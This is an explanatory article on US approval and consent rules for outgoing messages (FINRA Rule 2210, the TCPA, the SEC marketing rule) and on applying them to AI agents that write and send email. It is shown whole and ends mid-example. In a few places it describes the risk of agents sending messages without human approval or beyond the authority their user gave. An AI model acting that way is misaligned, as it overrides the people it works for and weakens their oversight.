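# Approval and consent before a message is sent: FINRA Rule 2210, US robocall law and AI agents

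## Approval by the sender and consent from the recipient

Several US rules stop a business from sending a message until somebody has agreed to it. At a brokerage, a supervisor must approve most advertising before the public sees it. A company must get people's permission before making automated sales calls to them. The brokerage supervisor works for the sender and judges the content, while the recipient of a sales call agrees to be contacted without knowing what the caller will say.

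Regulators wrote these rules when a person composed each message, or at least recorded it. AI agents can now compose and send messages themselves. These are AI systems that carry out tasks through tools such as email, a browser or a telephone line, with little step-by-step direction. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI's Dots can send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user has opened to them. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had just extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscribers to its $20-a-month subscribers.

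When software can write and send a message by itself, who, if anyone, should have to agree first? The question mainly concerns external messages: emails, texts, calls, posts or form submissions that reach someone outside the organisation or household using the agent. The rules for brokerages and for automated calls differ considerably on this, as two ordinary messages illustrate.

### A fund advertisement and a sales call

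Suppose a brokerage wants to email an advertisement for a mutual fund to several thousand customers. The brokerage is a broker-dealer, a firm that buys and sells securities for its customers, for its own account, or both. Any broker-dealer that sells securities to the US public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, and join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private not-for-profit organisation that examines its member firms and disciplines those that break the rules. It is a "self-regulatory organisation", which means that the industry helps to govern itself: people from member firms sit on FINRA's board, although governors from outside the industry hold the majority, and the SEC regularly examines FINRA, as FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) explains.

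FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210) requires a registered principal to approve the advertisement before the firm uses it. A registered principal is a supervisor at the brokerage who has passed the qualifying examinations and registered with FINRA as a principal. The principal decides whether the content is good enough to publish, including whether it is fair and balanced and whether it leaves out a fact that an investor would need. Nobody asks the customers whether they want to read about the fund, and the principal need not consider whether they do.

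If the advertisement is misleading, the brokerage is responsible for it. FINRA can discipline both the firm and the people who work there, with penalties ranging from restitution to investors to a ban from the industry's membership. Firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generated them, as FINRA repeated in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a proposal to revise Rule 2210.

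If a company selling solar panels wants to call several thousand mobile phones with a recorded message, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) governs the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules under the Act and can penalise callers who break them. Congress oversees the FCC, an independent government agency that regulates radio, television, wire, satellite and cable communications.

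The TCPA lets the person who will receive the call decide whether a company may call them in this way. Outside an emergency, the company needs that person's "prior express consent", in the words of the codified Act, govinfo's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. The recipient does not hear the script beforehand, and the Act does not require anyone at the company to check it. A recipient who has not consented can sue the caller for $500 for each violation, or for the actual loss if that is greater, and a court may triple the sum if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The FCC can also impose penalties.

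Congress regulated sales calls without looking at what the callers say because of how people experienced the calls. In *Public Law 102-243* (1991), it recorded evidence that people at home regarded automated and prerecorded calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". On that view, an honest recorded pitch for a good product intrudes on the household as much as a dishonest one, so vetting the script would not prevent the harm. The harm in a misleading fund advertisement comes from its content, so it can harm even a customer who was happy to receive the email.

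Sender approval and recipient consent therefore each address a problem that the other does not. A principal can approve a balanced advertisement that thousands of recipients did not want, and a homeowner can consent to calls and then hear a false claim about how much solar panels will save. Other laws forbid fraud, but they are generally enforced after the call. Some messages could require both safeguards. For example, a brokerage that sent a fund advertisement by automated text might need a principal to approve the wording and every customer on the list to consent.

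A principal approves a particular text, while a recipient consents to calls from a particular caller. One approval covers every copy of the text, and one consent may cover many calls with different scripts. If an AI agent writes a separate email for each of a thousand customers, approving them all means approving a thousand texts instead of one, but the number of consents stays the same. FINRA lists the potential speed and volume of AI-generated communications among the things that make prior approval hard to apply.

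A recipient's consent does not address some of the faults that people fear most in AI agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive who helps lead its work on generative AI, lists first the risk that an agent acts "without human validation and approval", and next the risk that it exceeds the authority its user gave or meant to give. Someone who has agreed to hear from a company cannot catch either fault, because only a person on the sender's side can know whether anybody there meant to send a particular message.

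### Approving one message or a whole system

A sender can approve messages without having a person read each one. Under action-level approval, a person approves a particular message before it goes out. Under system-level approval, a person approves the tool, template or procedure, and messages then go out without separate approval. The principal who signs off on the fund advertisement gives action-level approval, even though thousands of copies follow, because the principal has seen the exact words customers will read. A clinic manager who approves a template for appointment reminders and lets the software fill in names and times gives system-level approval.

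They differ in how much the approver knows. Someone who approves a single email can see the wording and the address, and perhaps the earlier correspondence. The clinic manager knows what kind of message will go out but cannot foresee the reminder that reaches the family of a patient who died last week. A fixed template at least limits the surprises to the blanks. An AI agent composes the whole message, so a person who approves the agent in advance is approving wording that has not been written yet.

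A recipient's consent looks rather like system-level approval, because both give standing permission for messages that nobody has written yet. But the recipient has had no chance to inspect the system or set its limits.

Commercial products offer both action-level and system-level approval. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then shares. For action-level approval, whoever sets up an agent can make it ask for permission before a sensitive step, such as sending an email. For system-level approval, administrators at larger customers can control which tools and actions each group of users may give to agents. These are settings, however, and a team may leave the request for permission switched off.

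Guides for engineers tend to be firmer about email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes sending an email with deleting files and making purchases, as irreversible actions that need explicit human confirmation. It gives the rule in the form of a test. The agent hands the decision to a person if any one of three conditions holds:

- the estimated probability of success, *p*, is below a set threshold, *τ*;
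- the action belongs to the set of irreversible actions;
- the cost is above the amount, *B*, that the agent may spend on its own.

Email is on the irreversible list, and that one condition is enough to make the agent stop, however confident it is. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of its draft still has to stop, though at that confidence it could go ahead with a minor action that someone can reverse.

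Such a strict rule would interrupt users often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. It proposes sorting actions before anyone sees them, according to whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. The software always blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. This combines the two levels, because somebody approves the sorting rules in advance and the rules then pick out the actions that need individual approval. If the software wrongly classifies a dangerous email as low-risk, however, the email goes out without anyone reviewing it.

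*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a mixture in a system for running scientific computing jobs. The system has three settings. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user carries out. At "approve", the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for every job it submits and for any change outside the user's own project folders. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. Reading logs or documentation never needs approval. The developers had not moved any class of action to autopilot. Their division between reading and acting suits messages too, although submitting a computing job is not the same as writing to a stranger. The agent may look at anything relevant, but a person confirms the step that starts something elsewhere.

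### Review before and after sending

A reviewer can also check messages after they are sent, rather than holding them until the review is finished. The reviewer may read every message, a sample, or a log. System-level approval usually needs this later review, because otherwise no one would look at the individual messages. OpenAI, for example, gives administrators a record of each agent's runs and the power to suspend an agent.

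*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five roles for the user, and the user's part in reviewing the agent's work changes with the role. At the first level, the "operator" plans the work and invokes the agent or approves its actions. At the fourth, the agent contacts the "approver" only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval for something consequential. At the fifth, the "observer" can read activity logs but can intervene only by using an emergency off switch. The switch can prevent further external messages, but by then the message that alarmed the observer has already reached its recipient.

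Senders can do very little to take a message back. The "undo" button in an email program typically works by holding the email for a few seconds before sending it, which gives the sender a brief chance to review it. Once the message has been delivered, the sender can only send a correction, which may arrive after the recipient has acted on the original.

Besides the approval that a firm's own principal gives, FINRA's staff review certain advertisements themselves. These include advertisements that compare a fund with its competitors using a ranking the fund company devised. A firm must currently submit such an advertisement in advance and wait to use it until it has made any changes the staff require. In 2025, staff reviews of advance submissions took 17 business days on average. In 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms publish immediately and submit the advertisement within 10 business days.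 Staff reviews of material already in use averaged 15 business days, so investors could see a faulty ranking for about 25 business days, or five weeks, before the firm heard of the fault.

FINRA acknowledged that more investors might "receive and act upon" false or misleading information in the meantime. It judged the risk to be low, partly because only about 13 per cent of these advertisements (176 of 1,315 submitted from 2023 to 2025) had failed to meet its standards, compared with 24 per cent of everything that firms submitted before use. The comparison is fair but limited, because it counts advertisements, while the harm depends on how many people bought a fund because of a misleading one. Those investors can learn from a correction five weeks later that they were misled, but the correction does not return their money.

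A recorded sales call cannot be corrected afterward, even in principle, because the intrusion is complete when the phone rings. An apology by telephone would disturb the recipient again. Damages of $500 may compensate the recipient and discourage the caller, but consent can protect the household's quiet only if the caller obtains it before calling.

Whether review before sending is worth the delay depends on how soon the recipient is likely to act and whether anyone can reverse what the recipient does. An email can't be recalled, but some mistakes are easy to correct afterward. If an agent emails a colleague at another firm the wrong time for next month's meeting, a second email will fix the mistake with only slight embarrassment. But if it sends a customer the wrong bank details on the day a large payment is due, the money may be gone within the hour.

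## How FINRA Rule 2210 requires a principal to approve retail communications

Rule 2210 requires a brokerage to get approval before sending a message that promotes something and will reach more than a few ordinary investors. The brokerage can send most other messages without prior approval and check them later, or check only some of them. Which treatment a message gets depends on who will receive it, how many people will receive it, and its purpose.

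### Sorting messages by audience

FINRA divides written messages, including electronic ones, into three categories.

| Category | Audience | Principal's approval before use | Filing with FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | Required, with exceptions | Required for some products and for new firms |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | Left to the firm's procedures | Not normally required |
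| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Left to the firm's procedures | Not normally required |

A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm. Institutional investors include government bodies, other brokerages, employee benefit plans with at least 100 participants, and any person or company with total assets of at least $50 million. An individual with $10 million in total assets is therefore a retail investor.

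Some firms wanted FINRA to lower the $50 million threshold to $5 million. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2012), the order that approved the present rule, records that FINRA refused because brokerages had misled "accredited investors", people rich enough that securities law allows them to buy riskier private offerings. In one case, a firm had emailed such investors claims of returns of up to 100 per cent a year, with no historical support.

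FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29* explains that a telephone script counts as a written retail communication if brokers use it with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, even though the customers only hear it. A principal does not have to approve a broker's unscripted remarks at a seminar, but the firm must have procedures for supervising such appearances, and its slides and handouts count as written communications.

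A firm must treat a message as retail if the firm has reason to believe that retail investors will get it, even if the firm addresses the message to an institution. A label reading "for institutional use only" helps, but FINRA told the SEC that the label would have no effect if a salesperson then told the recipient to distribute the document freely.

The same basic content standards, including fairness and balance, apply to all three categories. The category determines who checks the message, and when.

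### What approval involves

An "appropriately qualified" registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Principals take different examinations for different parts of the business, and the qualification must fit the product. The Series 26, for example, covers mutual funds and variable insurance products. FINRA says in its FAQ on the rule that a principal with only that qualification cannot approve an advertisement for a business development company, which invests mainly in smaller businesses. The firm needs someone with a broader qualification, such as the Series 24 for general securities principals.

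A supervisory analyst, who has a separate qualification for reviewing research, may approve research reports in place of a principal. In August 2011 several large banks asked FINRA to let these analysts approve other research material too, and FINRA declined. The banks wrote again in January 2012, arguing that the analysts were better judges of research than someone who had passed only a general principal's examination. That March FINRA granted part of the request, and analysts may now approve such material if they have technical expertise in the product it covers.

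Rule 2210 is much less specific about how the principal should reach a decision. It sets no checklist or minimum review time, and the principal need not write down any reasons. The firm must keep a copy of the communication and record the dates of first and last use, the approving principal's name, the approval date, and the source of any chart or table. If no principal approved the communication before use, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. Federal rules require brokerages to keep these records for at least three years.

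The approver should also have some independence from the author. FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, the general rule on how brokerages oversee their staff, requires procedures that stop supervisors from supervising their own activities or reporting to the people they supervise. A firm too small to meet this requirement may depart from it if it documents why. In a one-person brokerage, the same person may write and approve an advertisement.

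### Retail communications that need no approval

A firm may use another member's advertisement without its own principal's approval if FINRA's staff have already reviewed the advertisement and written to the other member that it appears consistent with the standards. The borrowing firm must not materially alter it or use it in a way that conflicts with the letter. For example, once a principal at a mutual fund's distributor has approved a brochure and FINRA's staff have cleared it, many brokerages can hand it out without approving it themselves.

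There are three further exceptions, and each comes with a condition: the firm must supervise the material in the way it supervises correspondence.

The broadest exception covers retail communications that neither make a financial or investment recommendation nor otherwise promote the firm's products or services. A brokerage can tell 100,000 customers that their statements are online, or when a security they own is expected to pay a dividend, without a principal's prior approval. It can also publish a general comment on the day's markets or explain how a retirement account works.

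If an employee retirement plan drops one fund and adds another, a notice that only tells participants about the change is not promotional. Adding a headline that promotes the new fund would generally make it promotional. An association of lawyers who represent investors wanted FINRA to limit the exception to purely administrative messages. FINRA had originally proposed that wording but dropped it after numerous commenters called it unclear. It also declined to exempt all "educational" material, because a firm may publish a primer on an asset class to interest readers in what it sells.

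A second exception covers posts in an "online interactive electronic forum", such as replies in a social media discussion, because a broker cannot hold a real-time conversation while a principal approves each reply. FINRA distinguishes this interactive content from "static" content, which typically stays up longer, lacks the immediacy of a conversation, and still needs a principal's approval. In its 2026 notice, FINRA conceded that the distinction had become hard to apply. A typical post looks static because only its author can change the text, but it also looks interactive because other users can immediately comment on it and share it. The forum exception also applies to promotional posts, so the classification can determine whether anyone checks a sales claim before the public reads it.

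Certain market commentary and technical analysis that falls outside the definition of a research report is also exempt, unless it contains a recommendation. FINRA relaxed the rules for such "market letters" in 2009 so that firms could get timely analysis to traders without waiting for a principal's approval. FINRA can also exempt an individual firm from the approval duty for good cause, but said it intended to do so only in unique circumstances.

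A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it with FINRA, even if one of these exceptions would otherwise apply.

### How firms supervise correspondence

Under Rule 3110, a firm reviews correspondence based on risk instead of having a principal approve each message. The firm's written procedures set out which messages a principal reviews before use and which the firm checks by other means. These procedures must suit the firm's business, size, structure and customers.

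FINRA requires the firm's review to cover incoming and outgoing letters and emails and to identify customer complaints, instructions, messages that concern customers' money or securities, and any subject that securities law or FINRA's rules require the firm to review. The firm decides how much else to review based on the risk. For example, it might use software to flag emails that contain the word "guaranteed" and have a principal read those and a random sample of the rest.

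A firm that lets some correspondence go out without reviewing it first must train its staff in the firm's procedures, document the training, and monitor whether staff follow the procedures. The principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered people but remains responsible for the result.

The firm must also keep records of the review that identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and whatever the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Firms have similar freedom with institutional communications. They write their own review procedures, but must provide training and follow-up if a principal does not review every communication before it is sent.

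### From six categories to three

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), already required a principal to approve advertisements, sales literature and reprints of independent articles before use. The New York Stock Exchange had a similar rule for its members, so a firm that belonged to both had to comply with two sets of requirements.

The NASD rules sorted communications into six categories, based partly on a message's form and partly on its audience. A billboard was an advertisement, a brochure was sales literature, and a call-in radio show was a public appearance. FINRA reduced the six categories to three when it combined the two rulebooks. The SEC approved the new Rule 2210 in March 2012, and it took effect on 4 February 2013. Rule 3110 replaced the separate NASD rule on supervision on 1 December 2014, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10*.

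The rewrite also changed how firms counted recipients. Under the NASD definition, firms could send correspondence to any number of existing retail customers, but to fewer than 25 prospective ones within 30 days. One brokerage asked FINRA to keep treating all messages to existing customers as correspondence. FINRA refused because it thought promotional material for large numbers of retail investors deserved extra scrutiny, even if those investors were already customers.

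The change was smaller than it appears from the definitions. The old rules already required a principal to approve promotional correspondence sent to 25 or more existing customers within 30 days. The rewrite raised that threshold to 26 and counted customers and prospects together. It also loosened the rules in one respect. The exception for material that neither recommends nor promotes anything had covered only letters to existing customers, and the rewrite extended it to all retail communications.

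### The 26th client

Suppose a broker writes a short note recommending a particular bond fund and emails it to 25 clients, all retail investors, on 1 March. The note is correspondence, so the broker can send it before a principal has seen it if the firm's procedures allow that. On 20 March the broker sends the same note to one more client.

The note has now reached more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, which makes it a retail communication. A principal must approve it before use, and the firm must record the principal's name and the date. Because the note recommends a specific fund, the firm must also file it with FINRA. The wording is the same as before, and the note must still be fair and balanced.

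If a principal first sees the note on 20 March, the review can protect only the 26th client, because the other 25 have had the note for nearly three weeks. The definition counts recipients over the whole 30 days but does not specify what a firm should do about copies it has already sent. The safe course is to get approval before the first email whenever a broker might later send the note more widely.

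Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

- If the broker waits until 31 March, no period of 30 calendar days includes both mailings, and the note remains correspondence.
- If the 26th recipient is a pension plan that qualifies as an institutional investor, the number of retail investors stays at 25.
- If one of the 25 forwards the note to a relative, the firm is generally not responsible for the extra reader, although FINRA says this depends on the circumstances.
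- If the note only announces that the office will close for a holiday, it needs no approval however many clients receive it.

The note is as accurate with 26 recipients as it is with 25. According to the SEC's summary, FINRA explained that firms should have more flexibility when they write to a limited number of people, and that large audiences call for more scrutiny. The economic case for this is that a misleading sentence can harm more people when more people read it, while the principal's work in checking it stays the same.

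The number of recipients is still a poor measure of the harm to any one of them. A widow who moves her life savings because of one email may lose more money than 1,000 people who see an advertisement and ignore it. Rule 2210 only partly corrects for this, by exempting non-promotional material and treating wealthy institutions differently. The SEC conceded a similar weakness in the 100-participant test for benefit plans, saying the test might not always be a "perfect proxy" for investors' sophistication. But a firm can count recipients before it sends anything, without guessing how much each person will trust the message or how much money they will commit.

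### Filing with FINRA

When a firm files a retail communication, the staff of FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department review it and reply with a letter.

For the first year of its membership, a new member must file any retail communication that it plans to use in public media, such as a website, a newspaper or television, with FINRA at least 10 business days before first use. FINRA can impose a similar requirement on an established firm that has departed from the standards. Firms must also file in advance the fund-ranking advertisements described earlier and advertisements for security futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock or a narrow group of stocks at a later date.

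As with the rankings, a firm may not use a security futures advertisement until it has made any changes that FINRA's staff specify. Rule 2210 does not put that condition on a new member's other advertisements. Advance reviews still took an average of 17 days in 2025, down from 40 business days in 2023, so a new firm that waited only the required 10 days could well have started using an advertisement before it heard back.

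Most other filings come after publication. A firm has 10 business days from first use to file retail communications that promote a particular fund or fund family. The same deadline applies to several other products that are hard for ordinary investors to assess, including certain mortgage-backed securities and notes tied to an index or a commodity.

A firm does not have to refile a communication that it reuses without material change. It also does not have to refile a template already filed with FINRA if it only updates the statistics or makes certain factual changes to the text. The template exclusion is close to system-level approval, because FINRA's staff see the template once and the firm then fills in new figures every quarter. The exclusion does not cover new sales language.

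Many promotional messages never go to FINRA. A brokerage in its second year that advertises its own trading app, without promoting any of the products that trigger a filing requirement, generally does not have to file the advertisement. FINRA can ask for it in a spot check, but otherwise the firm's principal may be the only person required to review it before customers see it.

### What FINRA found in material that principals had approved

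A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it, so FINRA's reviews of filings give some indication of what principals miss. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had to file before first use and found 24 per cent of them noncompliant. It also reviewed 172,898 that firms filed after first use and found 10 per cent, or roughly 17,000, noncompliant.

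New members submitted 1,295 of the advance filings during their first year, and 889 of these, or 69 per cent, were noncompliant. Those 889 made up about four-fifths of all noncompliant advance filings. Without new members' filings, the noncompliance rate for advance filings falls from 24 per cent to about 6 per cent, which is lower than the rate for material already in use. The higher overall rate for advance filings therefore doesn't show that principals are more careless when they know FINRA will review the material first.

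Inexperience is one likely reason for the new members' results. Their principals have to meet the same qualification requirements as other principals, but may never have received a review letter from FINRA. The mix of material also differs, because new members must file everything they put before the general public, including whole websites, while established firms mostly file material about specified products. FINRA takes the high rate as evidence that its first-year review is useful. The rate is also evidence that approval can be a weak safeguard when it comes from a qualified person who has had little feedback.

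Even the first-year review misses a lot. Of 339 firms that joined during the three years, only 153 filed anything under the new-member requirement. On average, a new member first filed 111 business days after joining, more than five months into its review year. Under the old NASD rule, the year started with the first filing, but the 2012 rewrite moved the start to the date of membership.

FINRA counts a filing as noncompliant if it has any violation, substantive or technical. Its staff commonly object to misleading language, weak disclosure of risks, or the way a piece presents past performance. But the published totals do not separate false promises from minor slips, so it is unclear how many of the 17,000 pieces could have cost anyone money.

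The filings were also not a random sample of what brokerages publish. The figures include only filings that FINRA's rules required, not voluntary ones. Most were fund material (150,295 filings), about 10 per cent of which was noncompliant. The 593 firms filed an average of 299 pieces each but a median of only eight, because a small number of firms filed most of the material. Principals may take more care over material that they know FINRA will read, so the error rate could be higher in advertisements that firms never file.

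The largest gap in the filing data is the lack of any comparison with messages that no principal approved. If 40 of every 100 draft advertisements contained a fault and principals corrected 30 of them, FINRA would find 10 faulty pieces. It would also find 10 if only 10 drafts had been faulty and principals had corrected none. Approval would be very valuable in the first case and worthless in the second, but the filing data would be the same. The data do show that a substantial number of faults get past a qualified person's approval, at least by the standards of FINRA's staff.

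### Firms that skipped approval

In FINRA's cases about paid social media influencers, no principal had approved the material. These cases are not a representative sample of what happens without approval, because FINRA pursued the firms after finding problems.

The first formal case of this kind was against M1 Finance, an online brokerage. FINRA found that between January 2020 and April 2023 the firm paid about 1,700 influencers to promote it, and gave them graphics and a guide to the services they could highlight. Each influencer earned a flat fee for every customer who opened and funded an account through a personal link, with no limit on the total. The influencers brought in more than 39,400 accounts.

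M1 Finance did not review or approve the posts before use, and it did not keep copies. One influencer told followers that they could repay a margin loan whenever they liked because there was "no set time period". A margin loan is money borrowed from the brokerage against the investments in an account. In fact, if the account falls below the required level, the firm can sell those investments without contacting the customer first. A principal who knew how margin lending works would have had good reason to stop that post. FINRA fined the firm $850,000 in 2024. M1 Finance settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to certify that it had fixed the problems.

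In a similar case in May 2025, FINRA fined the online brokerage Open to the Public Investing $350,000, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA penalizes another broker dealer for social media miscues* (2025). FindKnowDo's *FINRA Sanctions Firm Over Unsupervised Influencer Marketing* says the firm paid 110 people and gave them a "Content Creator Kit" with talking points, including that standard trades carried no commission. Some of them promoted commission-free trading without mentioning that other fees might apply. Customers opened more than 23,000 accounts through the influencers' links. The firm did not have a principal approve every static post, and it lacked records of who had approved posts and when.

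The fines alone seem to have added only modestly to the cost of finding customers through influencers. M1 Finance paid less than $22 for each account the influencers brought in, and Open to the Public Investing paid about $15, both far below the TCPA's $500 for a single unlawful call. The firms also had to repair their supervision, which may have cost them more than the fines.

A brokerage that outsources the checking still has a duty to supervise. In a much wider case against Robinhood, FINRA found that the firm had failed to adequately supervise influencers' posts, some of which were misleading. Robinhood had outsourced the task, according to Investment Executive.

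FINRA can prove missing approval fairly easily, because the firm cannot produce the approving principal's name and the date of approval. But a principal who signs without reading leaves the same record as one who reads every line. For correspondence, FINRA says that opening a message is not enough to count as review, and it requires firms to record what they did about any significant problem. Rule 2210 does not require that detail in the record of a retail approval, so careless approval may come to light only when someone finds a fault in the advertisement.

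## The move from mandatory approval to risk-based review

FINRA has proposed letting each brokerage decide which retail communications a principal must approve before use. The SEC decided against requiring approval a few years earlier, when it rewrote its advertising rule for investment advisers. FINRA wants to bring its rule closer to the SEC's.

### The approval requirement that the SEC dropped

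Investment advisers charge clients for advice about securities. The larger ones register with the SEC, which supervises them directly instead of through a body like FINRA. Many companies are both advisers and brokerages, so they have to follow two sets of advertising rules.

The SEC's old advertising rule for advisers did not require anyone to approve an advertisement before use. In November 2019 the SEC proposed a new marketing rule that would have required each adviser to have a designated employee review and approve its advertisements before distributing them. The employee would have needed to know the rule well but, unlike a FINRA principal, would not have had to pass an examination. The proposal exempted live broadcasts and messages to a single person or household.

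The SEC left this requirement out of the final rule, which it adopted in December 2020. Advisers had complained that compulsory review would be expensive and delay their communications with clients, especially because the SEC had proposed a broad definition of "advertisement". In its adopting release, the SEC explained that a separate compliance rule already required advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and that each adviser could fit those policies to its own business. It expected the policies to include "objective and testable" means of preventing violations, such as approving advertisements before use, reviewing a sample chosen according to risk, or approving templates in advance.

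An adviser can choose to approve each advertisement, approve the system that produces them, or review a sample. The SEC allowed this because mandatory review would have added cost and delay and overlapped with the compliance rule. Those reasons don't show how many misleading advertisements mandatory review would have stopped.

The SEC can still punish an adviser that has no suitable procedures. In 2024 it fined five advisory firms over advertisements showing hypothetical performance, meaning returns that no client's account had earned. The firms had not adopted the required policies on who should see such figures, according to Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*. The SEC has more difficulty bringing a case against a firm whose written procedures look adequate but work badly.

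The SEC declined to add a safeguard that advisers had never had, whereas FINRA is proposing to remove one that brokerages already use.

### What FINRA proposed in July 2026

FINRA published Regulatory Notice 26-14 on 9 July 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the review and supervision of brokerages' communications. FINRA had asked for ideas on modernising its rules in 2025, and it cites about two dozen letters from that year that raised Rule 2210, mostly from brokerages and trade associations. One trade association, the Financial Services Institute, responded to an earlier request for comment, Notice 25-04, by asking FINRA to consider risk-based advertising reviews and closer alignment with the SEC's marketing rule (ThinkAdvisor, *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules*, 2025).

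Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communications need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to ensure that the communications meet the content standards. FINRA based this on its existing standard for institutional communications, but added eight factors that firms should consider when the audience is retail:

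1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to help with it and people who endorse or approve it;
3. whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product or service of the firm;
4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party;
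5. whether it appears to be tailored to a specific audience or individual;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with the firm's or its staff's communications about particular products, services or methods.

FINRA does not assign weights to the eight factors, none of them automatically triggers approval, and firms may consider others. Currently, a communication that recommends or promotes something generally needs a principal's approval for that reason alone. Under the proposal, the recommendation would be one consideration among several, and a firm could decide that it did not justify approval before use.

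A firm that let some retail communications go out without prior review would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to make sure staff complied. Every firm would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out its procedures and give it to FINRA on request. A firm could continue to approve every retail communication in advance.

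Some approvals would remain mandatory. A principal or supervisory analyst would have to approve research reports for retail investors before use, and a principal would have to approve any communication before the firm filed it with FINRA. New members would therefore still need advance approval for much of what they publish, because they must file their websites and other public advertisements before using them.

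Firms generally file mutual fund advertisements after first use. If approval only had to precede filing, a firm whose procedures allowed it could publish one of these advertisements two weeks before a principal approved it. The filing requirement would therefore protect investors less when a firm advertises a mutual fund.

The proposal is stricter than the current rule in one respect. A new member's year of advance filing would again start with its first filing, so the firm could no longer use up part of that year by waiting to file.

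### Social media posts and paid influencers

FINRA would also stop distinguishing between static and interactive social media content. A firm would instead consider who prepared a post, whom it seemed to address and how it would spread. FINRA argues that these factors matter more to an investor than whether the post is part of a live conversation. A paid influencer may be unqualified or have a conflict of interest whether the content is static or interactive.

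The proposal could lead some firms to review replies more strictly. The current exception for online forums exempts a promotional reply from prior approval even when an unqualified person was paid to write it. Under the proposal, the firm would have to consider the writer's qualifications when deciding whether a principal should review the reply first. For static posts, the proposal would mostly loosen the rule, because a firm could review those it considered low-risk after they were posted.

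The proposal would also change what FINRA has to prove in a case about influencers. FINRA currently needs to show only that no principal approved a static promotional post in advance. Under the proposal, it would have to show that the firm's procedures were not reasonably designed or that the firm did not follow them. M1 Finance would probably still have violated the proposed standard, because it neither reviewed its influencers' posts before use nor kept copies. But a firm that kept every post and checked a sample after publication could defend its sampling rate as reasonable.

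### Why AI makes the current rule hard to apply

FINRA argues for several reasons that mandatory approval fits AI badly. The supervisory standard depends on how widely a firm distributes a communication and whether the communication recommends or promotes anything. A marketing department usually knows both before it finishes an advertisement. An AI tool that writes on demand may produce a passage for one client today and reuse it for 40 others over the next month, so the firm may not know at first which standard applies. The speed and volume of AI-generated messages make the problem worse.

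Firms also want to use AI to check communications. Commenters and others told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval was "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications. One AI system could then write a message and a second could check it, while a person supervised both systems without reading the message. FINRA is also exploring the use of AI to make its own reviews of firms' filings more efficient.

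FINRA would allow AI tools to form part of a firm's supervision if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. It suggests that firms consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review an AI tool. This would be system-level approval, in which those people approve the tool and monitor how it performs. However, none of the eight proposed factors mentions AI, and the proposed training duty applies to a firm's staff. Any requirement to test a tool before it writes to customers would therefore have to come from the general duty to have reasonable procedures.

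FINRA had already addressed chatbots in its FAQ in May 2024. A chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them, and the firm must supervise them accordingly. The messages must also meet the content standards. If the chatbot recommends a securities transaction to a retail customer, the firm must also comply with the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest.

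In its answer on chatbots, FINRA tells firms to look at the number of recipients, but it does not explain how to decide whether two slightly different replies are one communication. Suppose 30 customers separately ask a chatbot whether a certain fund is suitable for retirement, and it gives each of them almost the same reply. Each reply goes to one person, like correspondence, but 30 people have read nearly the same text.

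FINRA's guidance on AI agents is more general. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms consider where to keep a "human in the loop", how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. It warned that people may struggle to trace how an agent reached a result when the task involved many steps, and that a general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge needed for specialised securities work. Ruppert's blog post, quoted earlier, raises the same concerns. Neither document creates a new duty to have a person approve every message an agent sends.

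In Notice 26-14, FINRA also asks what difficulties firms have in supervising and storing automatic messages, which software generates without a person writing them. Examples include account balances, order updates and price alerts. FINRA has not yet proposed any special treatment for these messages.

### Five hundred notes a day

A hypothetical brokerage shows how much would change. Its AI tool reviews retail clients' accounts and emails 500 clients each working day, tailoring each email to the client's holdings. On a typical day, 380 emails only report facts, such as a bond's maturity date, 100 recommend a diversified fund, and 20 promote complicated products or quote past returns to sell an investment.

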